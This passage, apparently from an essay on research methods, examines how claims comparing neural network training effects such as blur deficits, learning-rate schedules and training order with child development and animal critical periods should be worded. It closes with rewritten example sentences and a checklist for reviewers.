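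After surgeons remove a cataract, a child can seek out the detail they were missing, whereas a network gets only what the experimenter supplies. This difference matters most for claims about repair. The barn owls that recovered as adults also needed a rich environment. So if ordinary training on sharp pictures fails to repair a network, that does not show that a child would fail to recover.

Samiei, Yiu and colleagues (2026), in *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists*, measured how much it helps people to choose their own tests. They asked 306 adults to work out which of four objects switched on a machine. In the harder version, two objects had to be on it together. Of the people who chose their own tests, 69 per cent identified the right objects, compared with 45 per cent of those who watched someone else's tests. In a third group, people proposed tests but saw the results of another person's,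 and 12 per cent succeeded.

The study's result is a reason to doubt that a first-person story about trying things can replace trying them, as some proposals for "raising" a model might suggest. But the participants were adults solving a small puzzle, so the study provides little evidence about how children acquire values.

Language models can explore when given the chance. GPT-5 found both the objects and the rule in 22 of 24 trials of the harder version, as did 34 of the 51 adults who chose their own tests. Samiei and colleagues report that models lag behind the top human explorers, but they defined that group as people who got everything right, so no model could have been more accurate. They also found that models did not consistently benefit from choosing their own tests.

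Post-training often includes reinforcement learning, in which a model produces outputs and learns from the rewards for them. An author therefore should not write that networks cannot explore. The author need only name the phase of training and say that the network being studied did not choose its training data.

Gopnik (2026), in *What Children Can Do and AI Can't*, uses stories about a golem, stone soup and a digital child to discuss the limits of AI. The John Templeton Foundation quotes her as saying that the golem story, in which an artificial creature comes to life and escapes control, does not describe current systems. In her interview with Tyler Cowen, she calls generative AI a "cultural technology", like print or a library, that lets people get information from other people. Cowen objects that newer models prove theorems and make small discoveries. Gopnik replies that the models reproduce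 patterns of human reasoning.

A claim about the timing of training data does not depend on whether Gopnik is right that a language model is only a sophisticated library. Even if she is, the order in which developers present the data could affect the result. Her view is, however, a reason not to call that training a childhood.

She also doubts a common picture of parenting, and thinks a protective carer gives children room to vary, so siblings in a caring family might turn out less alike. A developer who teaches a model values usually wants every training run to produce the same ones. If she is right, the way parents raise children gives little reason to expect early teaching to work in models. Measured effects of early teaching text would still stand, because they do not depend on the comparison with parents.

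### A changing body

A baby learns to reach and crawl while its sight is sharpening. Frank notes that memory, learning and processing speed all change substantially in the first three years. An image network usually has the same inputs and layers throughout training. When researchers blur its pictures and later sharpen them, they change only one of the things that change in an infant.

The experiment is useful for isolating the effect of blur. It shows that blurred pictures alone can give a network coarser filters, without any change in a body, but it does not reproduce infant vision. Building one developmental change into a network, as Mita and colleagues did with memory, removes only one of the differences between the network and a child.

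### Copies and second attempts

A researcher can save a network, train one copy on blurred pictures and another on sharp ones, and compare the results, which nobody can do with a child. Wiesel and Hubel used a kitten's other eye as a control, but the two eyes competed with each other, so the control was not independent. Evidence about what caused damage in a single network can therefore be better than any evidence about what caused it in a single child.

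Because a network can be copied, "permanent" is also the wrong word for damage to it. Unlike a parent, a developer can return to a checkpoint from before the deficit or start again with new random weights, although starting a large model again may cost too much to be practical. A more accurate description is that further training from the damaged state did not repair the damage. This change in wording does not affect the comparison between early and late deficits.

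Models trained separately on different amounts of text can also be mistaken for stages in one child's development. Frank trained separate models from scratch, on between 500,000 and 24 million words, to represent children with different amounts of experience. The models trained on more words did not build on the others, whereas a child's vocabulary at 24 months builds on the vocabulary at 18 months. He also followed single models through training, but this involved repeated passes through the same text, while a child hears mostly new sentences, usually once. Training one model continuously on new text would be closer to how a child learns, and would better test whether earlier learning speeds up later learning.

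Repeating a run with different seeds shows how reliable a result is for that network design, but the runs are not a population and do not show how much learners in general differ. In Frank's study, children varied far more in acceleration than the models did.

### The disclaimer and the abstract

In their conclusion, Achille and colleagues say they are not suggesting that networks are "necessarily a valid model" of information processing in the brain. In the abstract, which is all that many readers see, they write that critical periods are "not restricted to biological systems" and can arise in any learning system from fundamental constraints on learning.

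The abstract and the disclaimer are consistent. The abstract claims that the patterns are alike and have similar causes, while the disclaimer concerns whether a network is a good model of the brain, which is closer to a claim about mechanism. Someone who reads only the abstract still gets the right idea about the pattern, which the experiments found under the original training schedule.

The same reader could be misled about the cause of critical periods. In the introduction, Achille and colleagues say their result "suggests" that these periods "may" come from information processing, but the last sentence of the abstract omits both words. Pawlak later showed that resetting the learning rate removes most of the damage from blur, a finding that Achille and colleagues could not have known about.

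The abstract could have ended like this: "Image networks can show this pattern without any biochemical control of plasticity, so such control is not necessary for it. Whether animals' critical periods have the same cause is still an open question." This version is two words longer than the original sentence.

Achille and colleagues also explain that the networks and kittens were tested in different ways and with different deficits, but only in an appendix after the references, which a footnote in the main text mentions. The explanation would be more useful in the caption of the figure that shows both sets of curves, because readers judge their similarity there.

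### Three sentences rewritten

The sentences on the left are invented, but each makes a common kind of mistake.

| Claim | Overclaimed | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern | Like children, language models have a critical period for values. | Models given comments about values throughout pretraining made fewer risky choices than models given them only at the end. We did not compare an early gap with an equally long late one. |
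| Cause | Early blur does permanent damage because the network loses plasticity as it matures. | Sharp pictures did not repair the damage while the learning rate was falling. Resetting the rate removed most of it, so the schedule explains much of the effect. |
| Experience | A network deprived of normal sight in infancy suffers for the rest of its life. | A network trained on blurred pictures for the first 60 epochs made more errors at the end of training than one trained on sharp pictures throughout. |

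The first rewrite removes the mention of children because the experiment did not include any. It also replaces "critical period" with the result and states which comparison is missing, so readers can see why the term would be premature.

In the second, "matures" had to be removed because it implies a biological timetable, and "permanent" because a repair worked. The new version cites an intervention as evidence for its causal claim, and it uses "much of" because there may be other causes.

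The third rewrite replaces "deprived", "infancy" and "life" with descriptions of what the experimenter controlled, and "suffers" with a description of what the experimenter measured. It keeps all the information about the experiment.

### The assumption behind the experiment

Researchers can deprive hundreds of networks of normal input without asking permission, but they would have to justify doing the same to hundreds of kittens. Treating the two cases differently assumes that the deprivation does not feel bad to a network, or that it matters much less if it does.

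The assumption that a small image network has no experiences is reasonable, and many researchers would think it too obvious to mention. But they make it before the experiment begins, and the results cannot support it. An author can write, "We assume that these networks have no experiences that the deficit could make worse," so that readers who disagree know exactly which claim they reject. Stating the assumption also reminds researchers to reconsider it before running the same experiment on a large language model. If a network did feel something, restoring a checkpoint and repeating the deficit could repeat the experience.

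High plasticity early in training is not a reason to reject the assumption, since even two lines of arithmetic can have plasticity in the sense used here. In the interview, Gopnik suggests that babies are more conscious than adults in some ways because they take in everything around them, and she also describes their brains as highly plastic. But she is describing babies and does not offer plasticity as a test for consciousness, so her view does not make a network's plasticity a sign of experience.

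### A checklist for reviewers

A paper that fails one of these checks may still support a weaker claim. For example, an author who has not tested an alternative cause can still report that the patterns are similar.

1. **Likeness named.** Does the abstract make clear whether the claim concerns pattern, cause, mechanism or experience?
2. **Definition operational.** Does the paper specify the deficit, its window, the attempted repair and the final test, so that a result could have shown there was no critical period?
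3. **Control run.** Did the researchers compare the early deficit with an equally long late one, allow for differences in clean training, and use several seeds?
4. **Rival cause tested.** Did they reset the learning rate, or change whatever else could explain the result?
5. **Failure reported.** Does the paper include the tests, networks and deficits that showed no effect, and cite studies that found none?
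6. **Difference stated beside the claim.** Would someone who read only the abstract, or only the main figure, learn of the difference that most limits the conclusion?
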